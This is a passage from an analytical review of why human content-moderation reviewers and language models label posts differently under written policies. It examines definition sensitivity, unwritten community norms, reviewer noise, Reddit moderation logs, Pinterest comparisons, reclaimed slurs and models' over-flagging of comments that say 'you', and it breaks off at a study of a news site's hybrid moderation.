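People also read their own concepts into rules. In an example from Pita, people and a model seem to have made the same mistake. Researchers asked ChatGPT and human raters to judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates, then compared the scores with whether each couple had exchanged contact details afterwards. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the raters' at between 0.21 and 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated with the actual outcome at only about 0.12. ChatGPT and the raters had both taken negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

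The view faces a serious difficulty because people and models that substitute the same concept will agree with each other. To explain why reviewers and models apply a policy differently, a defender of the view has to show that reviewers stay closer to the written concept than models do, or depart from it in a different way.

There are some reasons to expect human reviewers to stay closer to the written concepts. Halterman and Keith point out that expert annotators in a pilot round ask questions, such as whether labour strikes count, while a model can return a plausible label with no sign that it had to guess. According to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), human annotators may share an understanding through disciplinary training and meetings, whereas nobody can trace a model's reading of a vague concept to a particular scholarly tradition. But meetings can also teach annotators a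 reading that is not in the codebook, and they would then agree with one another without following the text any more closely.

### Changing one definition

Changing a definition and giving both versions to reviewers and models would help separate these possibilities. A researcher could write a second version of the riot codebook that differs only in counting clashes with the police as riots. Each version would go to a different group of trained reviewers, so that memory of the old rule didn't affect the new labels, and the model would label the reports under both. In the earlier example, only the labels on the ten police reports should change. The researcher would also need a reworded version with the same rules, because rewording alone can change a model's labels.

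If the reviewers' labels changed and the model's did not, the model would be at fault. If neither changed, people and models would both be relying on the usual meaning of the word, and that reliance could not explain why they disagree. If both changed correctly, the model would be using the definition.

If this view is right, reviewers will respond to the new definition and models will respond very little. Models will also disagree with reviewers even where the reviewers all agree, especially when a policy defines a familiar word unusually, and the models' errors will tend to follow the word's usual meaning.

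Two recent studies count against the claim that models simply ignore written definitions. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 label texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. For every concept and model, switching to a competing definition changed, on average, between 1.8 and 7.0 times as many labels as paraphrasing a definition did. An earlier study, *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), also found that models generally gave an explicit definition priority over learned associations.

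A weaker version of the view could still be right. Definitions made the least difference for hate speech, changing as few as 2.9% of labels. The models may have kept using their own concept of hate speech, or the 600 randomly drawn texts may have included few on which the definitions disagree. Mamaev and colleagues measured how many labels changed, which does not show whether the right labels changed. A model given the revised riot codebook could change its label on five of the ten police reports and still be wrong about the other five.

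## The view that written rules were never the whole policy

On the third view, reviewers and models disagree because reviewers also apply unwritten norms. The first two explanations treat the written policy as the standard and look for a fault in its wording or in the model's reading of it. On the third, the model may have read the policy correctly and the reviewer may still be right, because whoever wrote the rule expected reviewers to rely on more than its wording.

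In *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, language models judged whether replies to people seeking support followed community norms, one of which is to avoid information overload. The models marked some long replies as violations, but human annotators accepted them because the person had asked for information or the situation called for detail. The norm's wording has no exception for people who want the information, but anyone who knows why the norm exists can infer one.

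### Rules that rely on their readers

Rule writers can't foresee every case, so a policy team can either keep adding clauses or state a principle and trust reviewers to apply it sensibly. O'Herlihy and Català (2026) defend the second approach in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*. Both work at Reddit, where many separate communities have their own rules and volunteer moderators. They call policy ambiguity "a deliberate design feature of principle-based rules", because it lets moderators handle new situations without constant rewriting, whereas very specific rules can create loopholes. For example, if a cooking forum bans a list of insults, a member can use one that isn't on the list without breaking a rule. A rule to "be civil" covers unlisted insults too, but only if the person applying it knows what the forum considers uncivil.

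O'Herlihy and Català do not test the claim about loopholes, and they are defending their own employer's rules. Their approach is the opposite of the "black and white codes" that Chakrabarti and colleagues describe. A company with thousands of reviewers needs such codes much more than a dozen volunteers who have moderated the same forum for years do, so the third view fits the volunteers better.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that Reddit's moderators go beyond their written rules. The study mixed comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017, collected for *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018), with an equal number of ordinary comments. Given only the community's name, ChatGPT predicted removals with an average F1 of 0.70 across 97 communities. With the community's official rules, it scored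 0.68. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached 0.81 after training on each community's past removals.

The past decisions evidently contained something useful that the rules did not. The comparison between the two ChatGPT scores is weaker evidence, because one prompt asked whether moderators would delete the comment and the other asked whether the rules prohibited it. Also, most removals in such data are for things like spam and abuse, which ChatGPT recognises without any rules, so the rules had limited room to help. In r/Games, a video game community, the rules raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.57 to 0.70, but BERT still scored 0.85.

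Meta has a long, detailed policy but doesn't rely on the text alone. When a strict reading of a rule would defeat its purpose, the company can set the wording aside under its "spirit of the policy" allowance. Only internal specialist teams may use the allowance, so frontline reviewers have to follow the wording. *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage*, a decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, shows how much the results of these two approaches can differ.

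In January 2024 an Instagram account posted a video of a beautician preparing a 14-year-old girl for her wedding. Meta's public policy prohibited content that "facilitates" forced marriage, but its internal guidance defined facilitation narrowly, as coordinating the transport, transfer or harbouring of victims. Several rounds of human review left the video up. Specialists then removed it under the spirit of the policy, because no rule banned support for child marriage but the policy's stated aim was to remove exploitation. The Oversight Board agreed with the removal but thought the public wording already required it, since selling beauty services for a child's wedding facilitates the marriage. A model given only the public policy would have disagreed with the frontline reviewers because it lacked the internal definition.

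### What a prompt leaves out

Someone could have written down the missing exception in the health example. Neumann and colleagues argue that a prompt also leaves out parts of moderation that no written exception could supply, because moderation includes deciding what the rules should mean.

On a large platform, specialists draft guidelines and then adjust them with help from moderators and outside experts. Palla and colleagues describe how new kinds of content force changes to the annotation guidelines, which in turn change enforcement. Moderators who help revise the guidelines learn what a policy is for. A model receives only the resulting text, and Neumann and colleagues point out that policy writers then have to write for a machine's interpretation instead of a person's.

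They argue that volunteer communities would lose something too, because the people who apply the rules there also write them. Moderators who leave daily decisions to a model stop seeing the cases that would have shown them a rule needed changing. They may begin to word rules so that the model won't misread them, and the model's limitations would then shape the community's norms. Some may keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, and members then couldn't read the instructions used to decide their cases.

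A member who appeals a decision needs someone who can answer for it, and a model cannot take responsibility. The meanings of a community's words also change over time, while a model has learned from past language. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions.

The paper argues from earlier research and does not follow any community through the change. Some of the losses depend on how a platform sets up the system. Meta's plan keeps people on the most serious appeals, and a volunteer team could meet every week to discuss its model's hardest decisions. Frontline reviewers at a large company already had little part in the deliberation, so replacing them loses less of it.

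### When a model settles a contested term

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a related danger. Ambiguity collapse happens when a model gives only one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally argue over and justify its meaning.

Suppose a town forum bans "disrespectful" posts about people who have recently died. The day after a former mayor's death, a resident writes that he took bribes and the town is better off without him. Some moderators think the rule protects everyone who has died, while others think it was never meant to shield a politician's record. A model labels the post a violation, and the forum removes it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list nine risks, all of which could arise from this decision.

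| Risk | What it means | In the mayor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative closure | People stop reasoning through the question | The moderators never discuss whether criticising a politician is disrespectful |
| Pedagogical erosion | People lose the skills that hard cases teach | New moderators get no practice and struggle when an appeal reaches them |
| Displacement of interpretive authority | The power to settle a meaning passes to those who design and deploy the model | A distant AI company has in effect decided what the town's rule means |
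| Epistemic narrowing | Other readings and borderline cases drop out of sight | The moderators see "violation" and don't learn that the post was a close call |
| Normative smuggling | A value judgment passes for neutral rule-following | The label puts respect for the dead above scrutiny of officials without admitting to a choice |
| Interpretive lock-in | An early reading becomes the default | The forum trains its next classifier on these labels, and the reading becomes permanent |
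| Monoculture | Many systems settle the term in the same way | Other towns use the same model and lose the same kind of post |
| Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups use one word in different senses, or lose a loose wording that had kept them together | Members who had each supported the rule on their own reading fall out once one reading wins |
| Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less able to live with open questions | Members expect an instant verdict on every post |

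The listed harms are possibilities, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call for research to measure them. They also accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. The forum must either leave the post up or take it down, and a human moderator would also have had to choose.

They give three reasons for worrying more about the model. One system answers a huge number of questions, so any leaning it has spreads widely. People tend to accept its answer as final, when they might have argued with a colleague. People can also appeal decisions by courts and other institutions because these have recognisable procedures and named decision-makers, which a model's answer usually lacks. A platform could reduce the last two problems by having the model flag borderline cases and pass them to a person.

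This position conflicts with the remedies of those who blame the text, such as He and colleagues, who treated disagreement among models as a defect and rewrote rules until it shrank. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that disagreement over a rule about "humanity's benefit" reflects real moral differences among reasonable people. They argue that the result might be worse if every model agreed, because nobody would notice that a choice had been made.

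### The case against unwritten norms

Members can read and follow a written rule and complain when a moderator misapplies it, but they may learn of an unwritten norm only when a post disappears. In *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023), the Oversight Board objected to Meta's spirit-of-the-policy allowance because Meta had not told users about it and there seemed to be no clear criteria for using it. The Board concluded that "secret, discretionary exemptions" were incompatible with Meta's human rights responsibilities, which include making its rules clear enough for people to adjust their behaviour to them.

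An unwritten norm may also be a bias that moderators share. In r/Games, Kim and colleagues found that moderators had often removed comments criticising game companies, although neither "be civil" nor a ban on low-quality comments obviously covers them. In 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the sample that contained the word "mod", short for moderator.

The 90% figure overstates the problem, because half of the sample consisted of removed comments, while Reddit's moderators typically remove about 5%. Adjusting for this gives roughly 32%, which is still more than six times the usual rate. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that the average community removed 102 items that did not mention moderators for every one that did. Such removals are therefore a small part of moderators' work, but the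 ratio doesn't show how likely a comment that mentions a moderator is to be removed, since few comments mention one.

Unwritten norms can also differ between reviewers, so two people who post the same remark may get different results. Dave Willner, who co-wrote the CoPE paper and sells a labelling product, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* that models decide more consistently than people. A model can also explain each decision, while human moderators often cannot give a concrete reason for theirs. On this argument, a model that keeps to the text is fairer because everyone can see the standard and is held to the same one.

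### The reply

Defenders of unwritten norms can answer that replacing the reviewer with a model still leaves more than the text to decide cases. Where the rules leave a case open, something in the model has to settle it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which different models used different implicit definitions of hate speech. Forum members can at least ask a moderator what "disrespectful" means there, but they have no useful way to get that answer from a model's training data.

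The claim that models are consistent is also weaker for hard cases. O'Herlihy and Català had a model judge 1,000 times, with little randomness in its settings, whether the decision in each of 100 contested cases was defensible under the rules. In 44 cases, the model called the decision indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of the runs. Half of the cases were chosen because the model had wavered on them before, so the share would be much lower in ordinary traffic. But these are the cases in which a reviewer would draw on unwritten norms. A model's explanation also doesn't prove how it decided, because it can be a justification after the fact.

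The secrecy objection is stronger, but a platform can answer it by publishing its norms. The Oversight Board accepted that a company moderating on this scale needs a catch-all like Meta's allowance to prevent clear injustices. It asked Meta to explain the allowance publicly and to consider writing any regular use of it into the policy. Publication may not be enough, however. Meta has a published exception for newsworthy posts, and the Board has asked it to clarify how it applies the listed factors.

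The Board also distinguished between two uses of the allowance. In the Sri Lankan case, Meta had used it to leave up a post that violated a rule's wording but not its purpose. Using it to remove a post that no rule clearly prohibits is more troubling, because the author could not have known to avoid it. This distinction seems sound to me whichever side of the dispute one takes.

Reviewers could use unwritten norms to excuse a post but not to remove one. This would meet the critics' strongest objection, which is that platforms remove posts under norms the poster had no way to know, and it would keep the leniency that defenders value most. A platform could do this by letting a model apply the written policy and letting people grant exceptions.

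### What the view predicts

If reviewers share unwritten norms, then in some cases that the written rules settle, most reviewers should make the same decision, contrary to the rules, while the model follows them. The two earlier explanations predict different patterns. If the text were at fault, reviewers would disagree with one another, and if the model were at fault, reviewers would follow the text and the model would not.

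If this view is right, people who have only the written policy should also decide more like the model, and less like it as they learn the job. A model trained on past decisions should learn things it could not learn from the policy, as BERT seems to have done.

Models trained on past decisions also pick up bad habits. Kim and colleagues gave classifiers for 60 communities 50 invented comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of the classifiers flagged all 50. A model that matches reviewers better after such training may have learned a norm, a prejudice or a crude association with a word.

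The view also predicts that adding text will not close every gap. Some norms are unwritten only because nobody has written them down yet, and a new clause would fix those. Others depend on judging what a general term covers. A forum can define "disrespectful" as "insulting a dead person's character", which rules out some readings, but moderators still have to decide whether calling a dead mayor corrupt is an insult or an accusation. Even the fullest version of one large Reddit community's rules left some decisions open in O'Herlihy and Català's tests.

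This view risks explaining too much, since a defender could call any reviewer's mistake an unwritten norm. In their own count of defensible disagreements, O'Herlihy and Català put unwritten norms and ambiguous rules in a single category. A better test would be to ask reviewers separately, before they discuss a case, why they departed from the text. If they gave the same reason, and applied it to new cases the researcher chose to fit it, they would be following a norm, whereas if each gave a different reason, they would only have made the same decision.

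## How often human reviewers disagree with one another

The difference between a model's decisions and a reviewer's is hard to interpret without knowing how much two reviewers would differ on the same cases. If reviewers often disagree, a model's decision that differs from one reviewer's may match another's.

### People who share a rulebook

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, ran the largest hand-labelling effort in hate speech research so far. Trained native speakers applied Twitter's 2022 policy on hateful conduct to 540,000 tweets, and three people independently labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 to 0.65 across the eight languages. The annotators also marked scams in part of the sample and gave the same answer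 on more than 97% of those tweets, but kappa for scams averaged 0.25 across languages because scams are rare and hard to label consistently.

A written policy helps reviewers agree. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic Facebook posts both by the platform's written standards and by their personal opinion. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 under the standards and 0.37 under personal opinion.

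Majumdar and colleagues had two annotators label randomly chosen Bluesky posts. The pair disagreed on 31 posts and settled 21 of them by discussion, refining the guidelines as they went. A third annotator decided the other ten. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the pair disagreed 163 times even with the refined guidelines. Most of the disagreements concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content.

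Expert reviewers also disagree. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), academics ranging from master's students to professors coded how 41 research papers described their human annotators. Two coders gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, and they disagreed mostly where the papers were vague. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched individual coders on 74.8% of answers, with an alpha of 0.60, so after correcting for chance, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Coders also disagreed in the 14 political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated.

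### Disputes in Reddit's moderation logs

Working moderators face different conditions from researchers' annotators. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, which record 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove a post or comment. It reports that one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators took opposing actions on it.

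Disputed cases account for 13.5% of actions but a smaller share of comments, because each case includes at least two actions. The 578,000 disputed actions can cover at most 289,000 comments, or about 8% of the 3.7 million in the logs. At least five in six comments received only one action, and the logs don't show whether a second moderator would have disagreed. The Reddit figure therefore measures how often one moderator overturns another, not how often two would disagree if both saw every case.

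Many of the reversals corrected decisions made by bots. Bots took 44% of all actions, and when a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time. AutoModerator, Reddit's configurable moderation bot, removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Moderators who restore such a comment are not disagreeing about what a rule means.

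It is unclear how many disputes involved only people, because two counts in the study are hard to reconcile. Cases with at least one bot make up 46% of disputed actions, which leaves 54% to humans alone. But when disputes are sorted by who acted first and last, 87% began with a bot and ended with a human, and only 8% began and ended with a human. Human moderators therefore contradicted one another on at most about 4% of comments by the first count, and at most about 0.6% by the second.

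Trolling is the stated reason in almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment, talk of suicide and brigading (members of one community descending on another to sway its discussions) also make up a larger share of disputed cases. Moderators often have to judge what the writer intended in such cases. Rules about formatting and links cause few disputes because compliance is easy to check, as with a title's length. These comparisons cover only the 594,000 comments for which moderators or bots left an interpretable reason.

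When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. But junior moderators may also hesitate to overturn a senior moderator's mistake because of that moderator's authority, so the last decision in a case may not be the correct reading of the rule. The rates may not hold for Reddit as a whole, because the communities had all chosen to publish their logs and most dealt with political or controversial subjects.

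### Models on the same cases

Alipour and colleagues then tested six models on 24,000 of these cases, 1,000 from each community. Half of the cases were disputed, and removals made up half of both the disputed and undisputed cases. Each model received the comment and the community's name, description and rules, and decided whether to approve or remove the comment. The reference label was the last action in the log. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on a balanced set.

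| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Every model did worse on cases that human moderators had disputed. But the models did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, so disagreement among people isn't the only thing that makes decisions hard to predict. They also did nearly as well on bot decisions that people had disputed as on undisputed human decisions, perhaps because a harmless comment caught by a keyword filter is easy to recognise.

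A comment's text often doesn't explain the moderators' decision. The researchers measured this by training an older classifier on the final decisions and checking how much each comment's text helped it predict the right one. Moderators removed one disputed comment whose writer was pleased that things were "on our way back up" and mentioned buying during quiet moments at work. The comment's published score implies that the classifier gave removal a probability of about 9%. The moderators presumably knew something about the thread, the user or a recent problem in the community that the text didn't show.

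Alipour and colleagues suggest that more capable models may not solve the problem, because these cases are inherently hard. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the cases are hard to decide from the rules and the comment alone. The models did not see the surrounding conversation, and a model that did might do better. The best score was only 0.61 even on undisputed human decisions, so much of the gap between these models and the moderators was unrelated to disputes.

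### One review against three

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has compared single reviewers, groups of reviewers and models against the same reference labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how often users see content that breaks a policy. The company's subject specialists provide the reference labels and settle disagreements among themselves. The baseline is a single decision by a trained professional reviewer who is not a specialist. The table shows how many percentage points other labellers' F1 scores were above or below that baseline in two policy areas that Pinterest does not name.

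| Labeller | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three models | −1.8 | −0.6 |

Adding two more reviewers improved on the single reviewer by about three points, which is more than the gap between the single reviewer and the panel of models. A model that trails "human performance" by two points may therefore be closer to one reviewer than one reviewer is to a group of three.

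Gemini alone did better than the panel in both areas. The panel seems to have combined the three models in the table. In area A, the other two models found fewer violations than the single reviewer, by 8 and 14 points, while Gemini found 4 points more. A majority vote corrects a mistake that only one model makes, but two models that miss the same violation outvote one that catches it.

Pinterest treats the absolute scores as confidential and publishes only differences, but these still set some limits on the scores. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) tested labellers on adult content in a companion paper, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash found 22.6 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer. No labeller can find more than 100%, so the single reviewer found at most 77.4%. The test set deliberately includes many unusual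 cases, so reviewers probably miss less in everyday work.

### Three forms of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, study why professionals reach different decisions on the same facts, as when two judges give different sentences for the same crime. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony defined noise as "unwanted variability in professional judgments". Unlike two doctors who give one patient conflicting diagnoses, two reviewers who disagree about a post may both have made defensible decisions. The variability is still unwanted, because a platform won't want the outcome to depend on which reviewer happened to see the post.

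strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises the three forms of noise that the book describes.

- Level noise is a difference in overall severity. If one reviewer removes 30 of 1,000 posts and another removes the same 30 plus 15 more, the other reviewer is stricter.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Two reviewers may each remove 30 posts but have only 15 in common, because one is harder on insults and the other on sexual content.
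- Occasion noise is variation within one person. A reviewer might leave a post up on Monday and remove an identical one on Friday.

Researchers can detect level noise by comparing reviewers' removal rates on the same posts. To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, they have to show each reviewer the same posts again after enough time for the reviewer to forget them. The Twitter and Bluesky studies collected one label per person per post, so some of the disagreement they found may be occasion noise, which would also appear if the same person labeled a post twice.

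The three forms of noise describe how decisions vary but don't explain why. A vague word such as "graphic" can produce level noise if one reviewer reads it broadly, and an unwritten norm that only some reviewers have learned can produce pattern noise. Noise is therefore compatible with any of the three explanations for why models and reviewers diverge.

A single model that labels the same posts repeatedly has no level noise or pattern noise between its runs, because there is only one labeller. It may still be consistently too strict, either overall or on one kind of post. Kahneman calls this bias, meaning the average error in a set of judgments. Replacing 1,000 reviewers with one model therefore removes the noise between reviewers but can leave decisions biased.

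Occasion noise is the kind of noise that models can share with people. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same post can get different labels on different runs. O'Herlihy and Català found this in 44 of their 100 contested cases. Developers can reduce the randomness by making the model always pick its most probable next word, but trivial changes in the input can still alter the result. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested models on judging social bias. When the researchers added informal filler words to the text, a Llama model set up this way changed about 12% of its verdicts, and a GPT model changed about 2%. Two users who post the same remark with different slang may therefore get different decisions.

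Level noise returns when a platform uses more than one model or prompt. On the adult content test, Tian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash under one prompt flagged a share of items 37.3 percentage points higher than a single reviewer did, while GPT-5, under a prompt designed to limit false alarms, flagged a share 6 points lower. Switching between these two setups would change the platform's strictness far more than replacing one trained reviewer with another is likely to.

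### What a majority label hides

Researchers often score models against a majority vote, which hides disagreement among reviewers. A post gets the same reference label whether three reviewers agreed on it or split two to one. Suppose two thirds of a platform's reviewers would remove a certain post. A panel of three drawn at random would vote to remove it 74% of the time and to keep it 26% of the time. If a model disagrees with the panel on such a post, the error may be due to which reviewers were drawn.

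Scoring reviewers against a majority label they voted on can also overstate their accuracy. Suppose three reviewers split two to one on 12% of posts. Each split leaves one of the three in the minority, so on average a reviewer matches the majority on 96% of posts, although any two reviewers agree on only 92%. Because the reviewers' votes helped determine the majority label and the model's did not, a model that agrees with the reviewers as often as they agree with one another would score below them. A fair comparison requires scoring the model alongside a reviewer who was not on the panel.

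Voting also can't reveal a mistake that most reviewers make. If reviewers at Pinterest each found 75% of the violating adult content and missed items independently of one another, a majority of three would find about 84%. The actual gain was 4 points instead of 9, which suggests that reviewers tended to miss the same items. Tian and colleagues read low agreement as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor training, and high agreement with many errors as a sign that reviewers share a misunderstanding. Finding a shared misunderstanding requires a standard from outside the group, and Pinterest uses its specialists' labels for this. Those labels may reflect things the policy's writers meant but never wrote down.

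Checking the votes afterwards catches only some mistakes. In the Twitter study, the first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected the label where necessary. This catches hateful tweets that two of the three annotators missed. A hateful tweet that all three missed was not reviewed, so a model that flagged it would be marked wrong.

Readers often cannot tell how much any of this affects a published score. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers. The papers gave information about annotators' training for only 18.7% of the tasks, and about whether the guidelines were available for only 34.1%. They also often left out agreement figures and how researchers settled disagreements, especially when the labels were used to evaluate models.

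## Which cases models and reviewers label differently

Reviewers disagree with one another most on posts whose meaning depends on what the writer intended. Models and people disagree on some of those posts, and also on posts that people find easy. The groups of people compared with models were quite different from study to study, and only some studies gave the people and the models the same instructions.

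### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group targeted by a slur sometimes use the word among themselves with affection or pride, which linguists call reclamation. A reviewer who knows the writer can usually tell this use from an attack, but the text of a post often doesn't show who wrote it.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used IYKYK, a dataset they had built earlier with colleagues. It contains 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, the slur for gay men). At least five members of the targeted community judged each post, assuming its author was also a member. By majority vote, they judged the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts and derogatory in the rest.

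The researchers tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B) and four systems built to detect harmful content (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard). Over all three slurs, kappa between a system and the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest on the b-word and low on the f-word, where it was positive or negative depending on the model family. On the n-word, every system except Llama 3.1 (0.04) scored below zero, meaning it agreed with the community less often than expected by chance. A system that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

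The models and annotators had different instructions at first. The basic prompt asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory but did not mention the author, so the models had to guess what the annotators could assume about the author. A longer prompt supplied that assumption and defined both labels. F1 for finding reclaimed uses then rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The missing assumption therefore explains some of the gap. Disagreement within the communities may explain some of the rest, since the annotators were not unanimous, but the study does not report how well one annotator matched the others.

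Chance and Chang also checked the moderation systems against their own policies. Llama Guard 3's policy on hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". A group member who uses a slur fondly does neither, yet Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. Omni-Moderation, which defines hate similarly, gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment, while it scored many derogatory uses of the b-word almost zero for hate.

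ShieldGemma's policy is less clear. It names racial slurs as a violation but permits positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur can fit both descriptions. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because the model became more lenient on a set where most posts were reclaimed. A platform that made the same change would also miss more real attacks.

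WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one. Its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, so this result shows that it is the wrong tool for social media posts but reveals little about how it follows a policy.

### Comments that say "you"

Slurs are uncommon in most discussions, but models also over-flag the word "you", which appears in a large share of ordinary replies. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd workers with no training as reviewers, usually four to a comment, had rated how toxic each one was, and the researchers counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question with the same definitions, and neither it nor the crowd workers saw the comment being replied to.

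The crowd called 7.6% of the comments toxic and Haiku flagged 22%. The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the crowd called non-toxic, grouped by how many second-person words ("you", "your" and so on) they contained. Detoxify is an older classifier. The last row compares a single crowd worker with the majority of the others.

| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
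|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One crowd worker | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Haiku called the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed its answer when the researchers replaced "you" with "they".

Comments that address someone may be ruder on average, but the word "you" itself causes some of Haiku's flags. The researchers tested this by editing only the pronouns. Among clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down a thread, replacing "you" with "they" cut Haiku's flags from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in similar comments raised its flags from 9.8% to 14.6%.

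This matters to researchers who use toxicity labels to study whether discussions become more toxic as replies pile up, as is commonly believed. Under the crowd's labels, the toxic share fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, while under Haiku's labels it rose by 0.93 points. Deeper replies address someone more often. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those at least six levels down. Rewriting every "you" in a 5% sample shrank the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's by two thirds.

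An invented case from the paper shows how a fairly good labeller can produce a false trend. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every level from 0 to 6. A model catches 80% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic ones at level 0, plus one percentage point more at each further level. At level d it flags

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × (0.05 + 0.01d) = 0.125 + 0.009d

of the comments, so toxicity seems to rise by 0.9 points per level although it is constant. The model's kappa is 0.58, higher than Haiku's actual 0.24. If its errors had not depended on the level, they would only have multiplied the true trend by the difference between the share of toxic comments it catches and the share of non-toxic comments it wrongly flags. A flat trend would have stayed flat.

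A model that agrees more with people can still show a less accurate trend. When the researchers made two models flag about as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku, now rating comments from 0 to 100, agreed with the crowd more (kappa 0.31) than Google's Gemma 3 did (0.26). But Gemma's labels showed toxicity falling with depth, as the crowd's did, while Haiku's showed it rising.

Model labels can also weaken a pattern found in human labels. Under the crowd's labels, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one, compared with 1.80 times under Haiku's labels. Haiku flags so many comments that the difference between the two groups shrinks.

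Yue and Vance found little evidence that crowd workers miss a subtle hostility in direct address that the models detect. Even among comments that no worker had objected to in any way, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those with no second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more. Another group of workers, who had seen the comment being answered, also found no increase in toxicity with depth.

Obvious remedies also failed to correct Haiku's tendency to wrongly flag comments that address someone. The tendency grew stronger when Haiku was told that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, when it could reason at length, and when it saw the previous comment. All seven language models in the study flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none, even when they flagged no more comments overall than the crowd did. Haiku had the same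 tendency, though weaker, on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages when given the same question as each site's annotators, but not in conversations between people and chatbots.

### Ten comments on a news site

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared an automated system with professional reviewers on real comments from AOL, which uses OpenWeb's commenting software. The automated system either publishes a comment and sends it to a person for checking, or holds it until a person approves it. A paid moderator trained by OpenWeb then makes the final decision. Afterwards, 863 registered users said whether each of ten comments should stay on the site.

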